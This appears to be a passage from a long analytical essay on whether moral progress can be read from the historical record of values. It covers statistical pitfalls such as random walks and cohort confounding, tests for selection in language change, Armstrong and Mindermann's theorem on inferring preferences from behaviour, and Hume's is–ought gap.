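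The limits of the scale can also make random drift look like attraction toward the middle. A culture at −0.9 can fall by only 0.1 but can rise by 1.9. If random steps are often larger than 0.1, cultures near either end will move inward on average. A fair test therefore has to compare the record with a random walk confined to the same scale.

### Chance runs and false trends

Nine centuries of data give eight steps. If each step is equally likely to go up or down, all eight will go the same way on a given value with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1/128. That looks like strong evidence of direction until we remember how many values the researcher is watching. The chance of such a run on at least one of 26 independent values is

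1 − (127/128)²⁶ ≈ 18%.

It would take a run of ten steps to bring that chance down to 5%.

Researchers can also introduce bias when they choose which values to track. Allen Downey had earlier picked 15 questions by hand from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. To reduce this risk, in *Do People Get More Conservative With Age?* he replaced them with 53 questions that a mostly automated procedure chose from 6,943 variables.

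Real values are rarely independent, which makes these calculations harder. Acceptance of five of the 20 behaviors in Gallup's poll fell significantly in 2026. If opinion had not really changed and the questions were independent, the chance of five or more false alarms at the usual 5% level would be about 0.3%. But the same thousand or so people answered all 20 questions, so a sample with slightly too many churchgoers could have lowered several scores at once.

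Ordinary tests for trends and correlations are especially unreliable on random walks, because each value includes every earlier step. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 observations long. A standard test at the 5% level found a relationship in about three-quarters of the pairs. When they compared the changes from step to step instead of the values themselves, the false positive rate fell to 8%.

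Time can also seem to explain a random walk. Nelson and Kang report in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* that a straight line fitted against time accounts for about 44% of the variation in a random walk with no trend, however long the series. Acceptance of divorce and acceptance of gambling could therefore each drift upward by chance for decades and appear related to time, internet use and each other.

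Working with changes instead of levels avoids most of these errors but makes a real push harder to detect. With only eight steps, a standard test reaches the 5% level only if the average step is at least 0.84 times the standard deviation of the steps. A weaker push could continue for eight centuries without the test detecting it, so a failure to reject random drift doesn't show that the change was only drift.

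### When many societies count as few

Comparing cultures helps only if they provide separate evidence. If a value is equally likely to rise or fall in each of ten cultures, and the cultures change independently, the chance that it moves in the same direction in all ten is 1 in 512. If the ten form two blocs, and the cultures in each bloc change together because they share broadcasters, trade and churches, the chance is 1 in 2. Researchers who compare societies call this lack of independence Galton's problem.

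Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, grouped countries by continent in one analysis and adjusted for the similarity of neighboring countries in another. The surveys covered 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. National averages moved further apart on 27 of 40 values, most of all on values concerning tolerance and self-expression. The share of Australians who considered obedience an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%.

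Rich Western countries can also move in opposite directions. Cyril Hedoin's *"Demoralization" and Moral Progress* uses Pew surveys from 2014 and 2025 to study how far people have stopped treating certain practices as moral matters. The United States moved a long way in that direction, while France moved the other way. But two surveys give only one step per country, and two countries drifting at random would move in opposite directions half the time.

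These results are evidence against every country being drawn toward the same values at a similar speed. They are less informative about Schwitzgebel's arc, which might take centuries, and other survey evidence suggests that countries share a direction. In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) estimated how opinion had moved on 33 moral issues in 94 societies. They randomly split the societies into two halves 300 times and compared how fast each issue had moved in each half. The correlation between the halves was never below 0.57. Across 25 issues, the changes in an earlier period and a later one had a correlation of 0.66.

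Societies can move in the same direction and still grow apart if some move faster than others, so the two studies do not contradict each other on most issues. The random halves do not solve Galton's problem, however. If Sweden is in one half and Norway in the other, both halves reflect whatever influences the two neighbors share.

Strimling and colleagues also tested a possible cause, that people change their minds when they hear arguments. In their theory, arguments about harm, fairness and liberty persuade nearly everyone, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity persuade only some people. Opinions with more support from the widely persuasive arguments should therefore spread. Ratings of the arguments had a correlation of 0.63 with the actual changes. The clearest failure was equal rights for immigrants, which lost support although the theory predicted a gain.

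Forecasts are a harder test because the theorist cannot adjust the theory to fit results that don't exist yet. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) forecast American opinion for 2020, before the survey data came out, and for the decade to 2030. They proposed to judge the 2020 forecast against a benchmark of no change since 2018. No change is the best forecast for a random walk with no favored direction, so if a theory reliably beats it, the change has some direction.

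### Age, period and generation

A real trend in a survey can come from people changing as they get older, from events that affect everyone at once, or from new generations growing up with different values. Social scientists call these age, period and cohort effects, and cannot fully separate them because a person's age and year of birth always add up to the survey year.

Suppose each effect is a straight line:

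approval = αA + βP + γC.

Since A − P + C is always zero, we can add any multiple k of it without changing a single prediction:

approval = (α + k)A + (β − k)P + (γ + k)C.

Suppose approval rises by one point a year for everybody, only because of events. The slopes are then 0 for age, 1 for period and 0 for cohort. Setting k = 1 changes them to 1, 0 and 1. Under these new slopes, events have no effect, people gain a point with each year of age, and people born in one year are a point more approving than those born the year before were at the same age. Both accounts imply the same answers from every age group in every survey, so more data will not separate the slopes.

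Some combinations of the slopes are identifiable. Following one generation through time gives α + β, and comparing people one year apart in age on a single date gives γ − α. On interracial marriage, α + β was positive for Americans who were already adults in 1991, but we cannot tell from Gallup's figures alone whether they changed their minds because they aged or because of what happened over the next thirty years. If we assume that aging has no effect on this opinion, α is zero and we can calculate the other two slopes.

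Few people would object to that assumption. It is also factual, so psychologists could look for evidence about it without deciding whether interracial marriage is good. Departures from a straight line are also easier to interpret. If every age group jumps by ten points in one year, no combination of steady aging and steady generational change can explain the jump.

### Tests for selection

Geneticists also need to distinguish directed change from random drift. A gene may become common because it helps its carriers, which is selection, or because its carriers left more descendants by chance, which is drift. In the Wright–Fisher model, the standard model of drift, each generation's genes are copied at random from the previous generation. *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change* (Newberry, Ahern and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to words, which speakers copy from one another.

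They took 36 English verbs with two past-tense forms, such as "sneaked" and "snuck", and counted each form in American texts from 1810 to 2009. If vᵢ is one form's share in the period around date tᵢ, the frequency increment test rescales each change as

Yᵢ = (vᵢ − vᵢ₋₁) / √[2vᵢ₋₁(1 − vᵢ₋₁)(tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁)].

The rescaling is needed because random copying produces bigger changes over longer intervals and when both forms are common. A ten-percentage-point rise over ten years gives a Y of about 0.11 if the form started at 4%, but 0.045 if it started at 50%. Under random copying, the Y values should average zero. If their average is too far from zero, the researcher rejects drift and infers selection, which here means any consistent bias toward one form.

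Six of the 36 verbs passed the test. The estimated false discovery rate was 30%, so perhaps two of the six were false positives. Newberry and colleagues also showed that a purely random series can form a smooth S-shaped curve when it is averaged into a few long periods. Linguists often take such a curve as a sign of a directional force.

How researchers divide time into periods can also affect the test's result. Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, repeated the analysis with 13 different divisions. Under most divisions, the test still flagged between three and seven verbs, but not always the same ones. It flagged "sneak" under almost every division into periods of varying length and under none with periods of fixed length. No verb gave an unambiguous signal. The general finding that most verbs showed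 no clear selection was therefore more robust than the result for any particular verb, which is a problem for anyone who wants to test a single moral change.

Karjus and colleagues also built an artificial series in which strong selection for one form gave way to strong selection for its rival, and the test classified it as drift. The test could likewise classify opinion about alcohol as drift if it swung sharply toward Prohibition and then back, even with powerful campaigns behind both swings.

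A later method handles changes of this kind better. Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable detection and quantification of selective forces in language change*, approximated the Wright–Fisher model more accurately, especially for shares near 0 or 100%. Using only the frequencies of Spanish spellings, they dated official spelling reforms in the 18th and 19th centuries with good accuracy. They warn that the strength of selection does not by itself identify the cause.

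People could form their opinions thoughtfully and still produce a record that fits drift perfectly. *Inferring processes of cultural transmission* (2017) explains that if each choice has a different motive, the choices together can show no overall direction. If a thousand people revised their views on euthanasia after careful thought, half toward acceptance and half away from it, overall support would barely change.

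### Recent work on moral attitudes

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, traced the whole path of countries' values over time to check whether language models reproduce cultural change. They placed 40 countries on a two-dimensional map of values using surveys from about 1999 to 2023, then divided the direct distance between each country's first and last positions by the length of its path. A ratio of 1 means a straight path. They classified ten countries as directional, four as stable, seven as candidate reversals and 19 as ambiguous.

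These labels allow for sampling error among respondents but were not tested against a random walk. Twenty-six of the countries had only three surveys, and so only two steps. If both steps are equally long and point in random directions, the ratio exceeds 0.7, the threshold for "directional", about half the time. It falls below 0.5, the threshold for a reversal, a third of the time. Finding ten directional countries out of 40 is therefore no evidence of anything beyond random drift.

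Bae, Shimao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change*, model direction and randomness together. Their equation for a society's state x is

dx = F(x)dt + √(2D(x)) dW,

where F is the average tendency from each state, D is the size of the random variation around it and dW is a random step. (Physicists call F the "drift", which is nearly the opposite of random drift as geneticists use the term.) They then compare the probability of the observed history with that of the same history run backward:

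Σ = ln[P(history) / P(history reversed)].

A simple random walk with no favored direction scores zero on this measure, and a positive Σ means that the observed order is more probable than its reverse. Across 148 countries from 1992 to 2022, histories of democracy, inequality and income were on average more probable forward than backward. The method could be applied to moral attitudes, and Bae and colleagues suggest cultural values and public opinion as possible future uses.

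Each country has only one history, so the method has to pool many countries and assume that they follow a common process. That process can also change. In English-language books, words associated with rationality became more frequent and words associated with emotion less frequent until about 1980, when both trends reversed. A researcher in 1975 could have had more than a century of data showing trends that were about to reverse.

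### Which direction is up

Tests for selection treat a value and its opposite the same way, so evidence of selection for tolerance is equally evidence of selection against intolerance. If v is the share of people who approve of something, 1 − v is the share who don't. Swapping the two in the frequency increment formula leaves the denominator unchanged and reverses the sign of the numerator, so every Y becomes −Y and the test returns the same probability.

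Testing for direction depends on factual assumptions about how long momentum lasts, how independent societies are, how aging affects opinion and whether the process stays the same over time. With enough evidence for these assumptions, researchers could show that some cause pushed values in one direction, then ask whether that cause was argument, wealth or propaganda. Bae and colleagues state that they assign no normative value to the direction they measure.

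If Schwitzgebel's survey found a magnet at +0.8 for racial egalitarianism, it would show where cultures tend to settle. Someone who attributes the pull to capitalism could accept that figure, and so could someone who thinks the correct value is lower. To conclude that +0.8 is right, we would need a further reason to think that the pull is toward moral truth. The philosopher Michael Huemer believes the long liberal trend provides that reason, which the economist Robin Hanson disputes.

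## What do the impossibility results on inferring preferences from behaviour add?

For most of moral history, historians have to infer what people valued from what they did and wrote. Nobody surveyed the magistrates who tried witches in the 16th century, for example. This report has so far skipped that inference by treating the record of values like a poll, in which people state what they approve of. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a theorem about inferences of this kind. It applies twice here, because someone looking for a criterion of progress has to infer past values from past practice, and then infer the criterion from how those values changed.

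### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. A *reward function* R gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. A *planner* p is the rule that turns this reward function into behavior, including any mistakes and biases the person has. If π lists what the person does in every situation, then p(R) = π.

Their example is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, which wins unless her opponent Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet instead of giving up the hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet both explain the call.

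The theorem is that for any behavior π and any reward function R, some planner p makes p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. For example, if Alice plays cards indoors, she might want to be struck by lightning but have a planner that is very bad at getting her what she wants.

More observation would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what Alice would do in every situation, including those that never arise. Other ambiguities are less serious. Doubling every reward, like doubling every value of G, leaves the ranking unchanged. Two different reward functions can make the same action best in one environment, but we can often tell them apart by watching a rational agent in many environments. This method fails if we don't know how irrational the agent is, however many environments we use.

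Three explanations of Alice's behavior are especially easy to construct:

- **Optimal by definition.** Alice gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and she always picks the action with the highest reward.
- **Pessimal by definition.** She gets −1 for doing whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and she always picks the action with the lowest reward.
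- **Aimless.** Every action has a reward of 0, and she behaves as she does regardless.

Mathematicians would call these explanations degenerate, because they fit any behavior at all and so tell us nothing about Alice.

Acting on a wrong explanation can do harm. Suppose an assistant makes decisions for Alice. Its *regret* is how much worse its result is, by her reward function, than the best result it could have achieved. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the assistant does, there is a reward function that Alice's behavior can't rule out and under which the assistant's regret is at least half the largest possible.

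The half comes from comparing R with −R. Suppose that under R the best possible total reward is B, the worst is W, and the assistant achieves x. Its regret is then B − x. If Alice's reward function is −R instead, the best possible total is −W and the assistant achieves −x, so its regret is x − W. The two regrets add up to B − W, the largest possible regret under R, so at least one of them is at least half of that. This is true of every R, including the one with the widest gap between best and worst.

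### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Most people would reject the lightning explanation as far-fetched, and a natural way to make that judgement precise is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that generates a description of it.

If a planner p and a reward function R explain Alice's behavior, one short instruction, "apply p to R", is enough to recover that behavior from them. So no explanation can be much simpler than the behavior itself. Each of the three degenerate explanations needs only the behavior and a few short instructions, such as "reward whatever she does", so all three are close to the simplest explanation possible.

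Reversing the reward function also adds little complexity to an explanation. If p and R explain Alice's behavior, so do −R and a planner that treats every reward function as p would treat its negative. Engineers often program a machine to minimize a cost instead of maximizing a reward, and the two programs are about equally long. We know that the machine isn't pursuing the cost only because we know what the engineers meant by "cost".

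Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If we count a program's running time as well as its length, the aimless explanation is still among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated would exclude all three degenerate explanations, but not mixtures of them, such as one in which a person is aimless on some occasions and optimal by definition on the rest.

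One limit of this part of the argument is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation of Alice's behaviour is the single character "0" and every other explanation is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code, but researchers have not agreed on a definition of "reasonable".

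The other limit is that Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. The sensible explanation is the one that matches our ordinary judgments about what Alice wants and where she goes wrong. They argue that it would have to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, digits from people's Social Security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also note that people disagree about what is irrational. Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, so choosing one explanation adds information that the behavior doesn't contain.

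A critic can reply that Alice's behavior is complex too. The shortest program that generates it might derive it from her real desires and biases, since those produced it. The degenerate explanations would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, and choosing the simplest explanation would give the right answer. The critic can add that physicists could always replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens, yet preferring simpler theories seems to work well for them.

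This reply is a good reason to treat the conjecture as unproved, but it doesn't affect the theorem or the reversal. A physicist who adds two cancelling minus signs to a law makes the same predictions and harms nobody, but an assistant who reverses both Alice's planner and her reward function will predict her behavior correctly and then try to give her the opposite of what she wants.

### Did values change, or beliefs?

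In *Mere Christianity*, C. S. Lewis argued that people stopped executing witches because they no longer believed in them, not because they had become more merciful. He thought most of us would agree that witches deserved to die if they really had obtained powers from the devil and were using them to kill their neighbors. On this view, the witch trials ended because of an advance in knowledge, while the moral principle stayed the same.

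The trials alone can't confirm this, because a change in either beliefs or values could have ended the executions. Let q be the probability, in a magistrate's opinion, that the accused woman can kill by magic. Let H be the value he puts on preventing the deaths she would cause, and C the value he puts on sparing her life. He orders an execution if qH is greater than C, or equivalently if q is greater than C/H. With q at 0.9 and C/H at 0.5, he has her executed. The executions stop if magistrates lose their belief in witchcraft, as Lewis thought they did, and q falls to 0.1. They also stop if q stays at 0.9 but magistrates come to value the lives of the accused more, and C/H rises to 0.95.

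Economists who infer people's preferences from their choices have the same difficulty. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares their methods with those of computer scientists, who call the task *inverse reinforcement learning*. In both fields' models, behaviour depends on what people want (the reward function), what they expect each action to lead to and how much they discount the future. Since different reward functions can explain the same choices, researchers need further assumptions, and they usually start by assuming that people choose rationally.

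Historians also have laws, letters and sermons. In 1735, the British Parliament abolished the crime of witchcraft and made it an offense to pretend to have magical powers. That fits Lewis's account well, because legislators who still believed in witches would have had less reason to treat magic as fraud.

But this evidence needs interpreting too. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, points out that what people say is also behavior, so adding it to the data doesn't escape the theorem. A person's statements might be as poor a guide to what they want as a dishonest politician's speech. Armstrong's historical example is a remark attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than foreign war as war is worse than peace. Before recording that ranking as Herodotus's preference, a sensible reader would ask whether the quotation is genuine, what Herodotus had experienced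 and whether he was exaggerating, and would answer using what they already know about people.

Armstrong describes an optimistic and a pessimistic view of how much such statements can help. On the optimistic view, a few labeled examples of preferences, beliefs and biases would be enough for a computer program to start reading psychology papers and novels as we do and learn the rest from them. On the pessimistic view, the three are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Some moral attitudes about purity, for instance, seem to use part of the emotion of disgust, so it is hard to say which part of the reaction is a bias and which is a value.

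Armstrong denies that the theorem implies radical skepticism. Historians can still infer people's values if they assume that people usually mean what they write in private letters. Few readers would object, but this is still an assumption about the planner, and it is less safe when the writer had something to gain.

Slavery is a harder case than witchcraft for this reason. In an online exchange, Armstrong argued that nearly everyone in history would have agreed that a person who would benefit from freedom should be freed if this could be done without harming society. Most defenses of slavery therefore relied on the claim that some people were better off enslaved, which was almost always false and usually convenient, or that the benefits to other people were large enough to justify it. The computer engineer Wei Dai disagreed, arguing that if there are no moral facts, slave owners simply gave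 their own welfare more weight than that of the people they enslaved, and racists gave more weight to their own race. These would be basic values, so correcting a factual error would not change them.

Dai cited speeches from the American South on the eve of the Civil War. One speaker said that Mississippi would rather see all its white inhabitants dead than accept equality with Black people. If he meant it, he wasn't mistaken about who benefited from slavery. But he was trying to win support and may have exaggerated. Armstrong conceded that racism could be a basic value, and that slave owners might have developed it to justify a practice they had adopted for other reasons.

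Self-serving beliefs make the line between beliefs and values hard to draw. Suppose a slaveholder believed that the people he enslaved were content, and believed it because thinking otherwise would have cost him money. His desires then partly caused his factual error. Whether abolition corrected his beliefs or overcame his values depends on how we classify motivated reasoning, and his behavior doesn't settle that.

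These readings produce different value trajectories from the same events. A score for "everyone's welfare matters" might hardly move during the 19th century if abolition mostly corrected factual errors, but would rise steeply if abolition mostly replaced a basic value. Modern polls have a milder version of this problem. Moral acceptance of executions may have fallen because Americans value murderers' lives more, or because more Americans think courts convict innocent people. A pollster can ask for reasons, but then has to decide how far to trust the answers.

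Suppose a propaganda campaign leads people to support a war they would otherwise have opposed. The campaign may have changed what they want, which they now pursue rationally, or it may have led them to act against what they have always wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both kinds of explanation fit everything people do with and without manipulation. They define overriding someone's preferences as putting that person in a situation where they act badly by their own reward function, so we can't tell whether the campaign did this unless we already know what people wanted.

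### From a person's behavior to a society's history

The same reasoning applies to progress if we replace the planner with a *mechanism of history*, a rule for how a society's values respond to which values are really better. The progress criterion G takes the place of the reward function, and the value trajectory takes the place of behavior. The degenerate explanations then become familiar attitudes to history:

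| Explanation | Of a person | Of a history |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal by definition | They want to do whatever they do, and always choose the best | Later values are always better, and society always moves toward the better |
| Pessimal by definition | They want to avoid whatever they do, and always choose the worst | Later values are always worse, and society always moves toward the worse |
| Aimless | They want nothing, and act as they do regardless | No values are better than others, and history takes its course regardless |

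Some of the proofs carry over unchanged. For any trajectory and any criterion G, a mechanism that produces that trajectory whatever G is will fit. (This was the flat likelihood case in the earlier Bayesian calculation.) Reversal also works as before. If a mechanism and a criterion explain the trajectory, so do the opposite criterion and a mechanism that treats every criterion as its opposite. These degenerate explanations are still nearly as simple as any other, because we can build each one from the trajectory with a few short instructions.

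If values change and later return to an earlier state, a ranking of value states can't count every change along the way as progress. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid the corresponding problem because their reward functions score actions in situations. Similarly, we can keep the rule "later is always better" by scoring dated changes instead of states.

The bound on regret carries over only if someone acts on the criterion, so it does not apply to a reader who only wants to judge the past. A government that inferred from history what progress was, and tried to continue it, would be in the same position as Alice's assistant.

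The conjecture about complexity does not apply to moral progress, because the arguments for it concern the variety of human biases. A sensible criterion of progress might be very short, such as "less suffering is better", though its accompanying mechanism would probably be complicated.

The two cases differ most in how plausible the strange explanations are. The one-line proof uses a planner whose choices don't depend on the person's desires. We can dismiss that planner by assuming that people's desires affect what they do, which hardly anyone doubts. But the corresponding view of history, that values change regardless of which are better, is one of the main positions in the debate, and some philosophers, including Harman, hold it.

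A historian also has much less evidence than Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who knows what Alice would do in every situation. The historian has one sequence of events, and can't observe how American values would have changed if the Confederacy had won the Civil War. This makes the negative result stronger, because any explanation that fits the complete behavior also fits every part of it. It also makes the problem harder to fix, because an assumption that would identify the criterion if we knew how a society would respond to every circumstance may not be enough when we have seen only one history.

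As in the earlier Bayesian example, a world that is improving by the permissive criterion and one that is getting worse by the strict criterion can leave identical records. A short proof in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) shows that any method using only the record then has at most a 50% chance of being right in at least one of the two worlds, however long the record is. Such a method is as likely to give a particular answer in one world as in the other, so its chances of being right in the two worlds add up to at most 100%.

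That proof no longer applies if we have reliable statements of preference, experiments or good reasons to exclude one of the worlds. We could ask Alice what she wants, or deal her another hand and show her Bob's cards. With moral progress, people disagree about whom to ask, and an experiment on a society would only produce another trajectory to judge.

### What a learner has to assume

Researchers have tried to infer human preferences using weaker assumptions than perfect rationality. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a program could learn an agent's biases from its behaviour across many tasks. The agents were simulated and moved around small grids where some squares gave rewards and others gave penalties. Some agents planned rationally, while others were shortsighted, overconfident or too cautious, and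 half of them also chose somewhat at random. A neural network was given 8,000 demonstrations and had to infer how an agent planned and what it was rewarded for.

Shah and colleagues first assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough to infer its rewards, because an agent that maximizes a reward behaves exactly like one that minimizes its opposite, in every task. They therefore added a second assumption. In one version, they provided the true rewards for 7,000 of the tasks. In another, they provided none but assumed that the agent was close to rational, so they first trained the network to imitate a rational planner and then adjusted it to fit the demonstrations.

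They scored each method by how much reward a perfect planner would obtain by using the rewards it had inferred, as a percentage of the maximum:

| What the program assumed | Average score |
|---|---|
| The agent is perfectly rational | 67% |
| The agent is rational but somewhat random | 80% |
| The true rewards in some tasks are known | 90% |
| The agent is close to rational, with biases to be learned | 86% |
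| The agent plans in the same way in every task, and nothing more | 3% |

When Shah and colleagues moved the walls of the grids, the network with the 3% score predicted 72% of the rational agent's moves, compared with 64% for the network that had started out imitating a rational planner. It could predict the agents' behavior well but had learned almost nothing about what they wanted, which is the failure the theorem leads us to expect.

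These were simple simulations, and learning the planner lowered the score for the rational agent. An exact model of that agent's planning scored 98%, about ten points higher than the networks did. The agents' biases also stayed fixed, whereas *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still improving.

A researcher applying this approach to moral history would need many histories in which values changed by the same mechanism. They would also have to assume either that the mechanism tends roughly toward better values or that certain changes were progress. The shared mechanism is a factual assumption, though a doubtful one for societies as different as medieval France and modern Japan. The other two assumptions are normative, and only they can determine whether the changes were for better or worse.

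### How wrong the model can be

Any model of how people pursue their goals will be at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much of this error we can tolerate when inferring preferences from behaviour. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means the functions rank all possible ways of behaving identically, and 1 is the distance between a reward function and its opposite.

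If people usually choose the better action but sometimes err at random, an analyst can misjudge how often they err without harm, because this mistake only stretches or shrinks the inferred reward function. But Skalse and Abate show that if the analyst is even slightly wrong about how much people discount the future, or about how likely each action is to lead to each result, the analyst can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward function and the true one. At that distance, the two are nearly unrelated.

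A small error about how someone discounts future rewards can lead to a huge error about what he gains or loses. Suppose a man values tomorrow's rewards at 90% of today's. Gaining 90 units now and losing 100 tomorrow is worth nothing to him, because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. We therefore can't tell from his behavior whether his reward function includes such an exchange, or one a million times larger. An analyst who thinks he values tomorrow at 91% will calculate a loss of 1 unit for the first exchange and a million for the second. The analyst's error grows with the size of the exchange, which the man's behavior does not limit.

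The finding about what actions lead to matters more for a historian. In the witch trials, it applies to what magistrates expected to happen if they let the accused go. Being nearly right about those expectations doesn't guarantee that a historian will be nearly right about the magistrates' values.

These results describe worst cases, and ordinary cases may be better. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behavior led to large errors about rewards, but the errors shrank as the models improved. An analyst could also limit the damage by ruling out enormous hidden exchanges as implausible, but that is another assumption about what people want. The theorems concern agents pursuing rewards, so they apply only by analogy to attempts to infer a progress criterion from a slightly wrong theory of how history works.

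People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone, and they regard the need for such assumptions as an instance of Hume's gap between is and ought. We share many of these assumptions about individuals, so we agree that Alice does not want to be struck by lightning. We share fewer about history, where a bishop and a headline writer can look at the same five percentages and disagree about which direction counts as progress.

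## Is this the gap between is and ought, or a different problem?

The Scottish philosopher David Hume described the gap between is and ought in one paragraph of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He had noticed that writers on morality would argue for a while about God or human affairs using "is" and "is not", then suddenly switch to "ought" and "ought not". It seemed inconceivable to him that claims about what ought to be could be deduced from claims of such a different kind, and he wanted these writers to explain how they did it.

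Philosophers still disagree about how much Hume meant to rule out. Some think he was only asking for an explanation of the step from "is" to "ought", which a careful writer could provide. Many others think he ruled out deducing any "ought" from an "is". Qu argues in *Laying Down Hume's Law* that Hume also ruled out probable inference, the kind of reasoning from experience that leads us to expect rain from dark clouds.

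Hume himself sometimes seems to draw moral conclusions from facts alone. He called fasting, celibacy and self-denial vices because they are harmful and unpleasant to the person who practices them and to others. Qu replies that Hume also relied on a moral premise, that harmful and unpleasant traits are vices. Similarly, someone who says that society has improved because more people approve of interracial marriage relies on the premise that approval is better than disapproval. Readers who share this premise may not notice that it was left unstated.

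In its modern form, Hume's point is that no consistent set of purely descriptive premises entails a substantive moral conclusion. Premises *entail* a conclusion if the conclusion can't be false when all the premises are true. The premises have to be consistent because, in standard logic, a contradiction entails everything. The conclusion has to be substantive because a trivial one, such as "either we ought to ban alcohol or it is not the case that we ought to", follows from any premises.

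### Prior's tea-drinkers

In *The Autonomy of Ethics* (1960), the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior gave arguments that seem to get from "is" to "ought" by logic alone. For example, if tea-drinking is common in England, it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The inference is valid because an "either-or" sentence is true whenever one of its halves is true.

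If that either-or sentence is a moral claim, Prior has derived a moral claim from a fact about tea. If it isn't, we can combine it with another nonmoral premise, that tea-drinking is *not* common in England, to derive the moral claim that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. So one of the two arguments goes from nonmoral premises to a moral conclusion.

*Mind the Is-Ought Gap* (Singer, 2015) explains that Prior anticipated the reply that the either-or sentence has no real moral force. Suppose that anyone who does what is not common in England ought to be shot, and that all New Zealanders drink tea. The same either-or sentence follows from these premises, and here it has moral force, because it implies that all New Zealanders ought to be shot if tea-drinking is not common in England.

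### How the barrier theorems answer him

Restall and Russell (2010), in *Barriers to Consequence*, pointed out that similar tricks work against rules that hardly anyone doubts, such as the rule that facts about the past don't entail facts about the future. Charles Pigden (2025), reviewing Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*, gives an example about the philosopher G. E. Moore, who belonged to a Cambridge society called the Apostles. "Moore was an Apostle" entails "either Moore was an Apostle or there will be a climate catastrophe". The rule probably needs to be stated more carefully rather than abandoned, and the same may be true of Hume's.

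Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, objected to Restall and Russell's first attempt at such a statement. He accepted their treatment of time but argued that "A is necessary" is a descriptive sentence that entails "A is obligatory". Gillian Russell (2021), in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, proved a new version that allows for such cases.

Her proof uses the standard logic of obligation, which starts with a set of possible worlds and marks some of them as ideal. "People ought to keep their promises" is true if people keep their promises in every ideal world. Suppose we keep all the facts fixed and change only which worlds are ideal. A sentence is *normative* if some such change can turn it from true to false, and *descriptive* if none can.

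Russell proves that descriptive premises don't entail a normative conclusion unless they guarantee that the conclusion will stay true whichever worlds are ideal. If they don't guarantee this, there is a case where the premises are true and changing which worlds are ideal makes the conclusion false. The premises remain true after the change because they are descriptive, so they don't entail the conclusion.

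Her exception covers Prior's first argument. If tea-drinking is common in England, the either-or sentence is true whatever the moral standards are. His second argument fails instead because its premises, taken together, are not descriptive. If tea-drinking is not common, the either-or sentence is true only if New Zealanders ought to be shot, and that depends on which worlds are ideal.

Even in the exceptional cases where descriptive premises entail a normative sentence, that sentence is true by every moral standard compatible with the premises, so it can't help anyone choose between those standards.

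We can apply the same reasoning to progress by changing the criterion G instead of the set of ideal worlds. If we replace G with −G, every figure in Gallup's series on interracial marriage stays the same, but "the change since 1958 was progress" turns from true to false. The series therefore doesn't entail that sentence. The exception applies to Prohibition, where the record does entail that banning alcohol and permitting it again were not both progress, because that is true whichever criterion we use to rank the two states.

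Another apparent counterexample to Hume relies on the principle that people ought to do only what they can do. Since 14th-century doctors could not vaccinate anyone, it follows that they had no duty to. Russell's exception covers this case too, because impossible worlds can't be ideal. But the principle doesn't help us find a criterion of progress, since one value state can be better than another even if a society cannot reach it.

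None of this implies that moral claims are mere opinions. Pigden notes that claims about the future can't be deduced from claims about the past for essentially the same reason, and nobody infers from this that claims about the future can't be true. He adds that the nonmoral facts may completely determine the moral facts without affecting the theorem, because the principle connecting them would not be a truth of logic.

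### Extrapolating a moral trend

Someone looking at Gallup's figures in 2022 might have reasoned that because support for same-sex marriage had risen from 27% to 71% since 1996, it would be even higher in 2026, and that the country would be morally better as a result. This argument crosses two barriers, first from past to future and then from is to ought.

The forecast was wrong, since support was 65% in 2026. The earlier figures could not have guaranteed the forecast, because the same past is compatible with many futures. They did make some futures more likely than others, if we assume that opinion will usually keep behaving as it has. Hume doubted that reasoning could justify that kind of assumption either, but almost everyone relies on it. More data would also have improved the forecast, such as how often similar trends had reversed in other countries.

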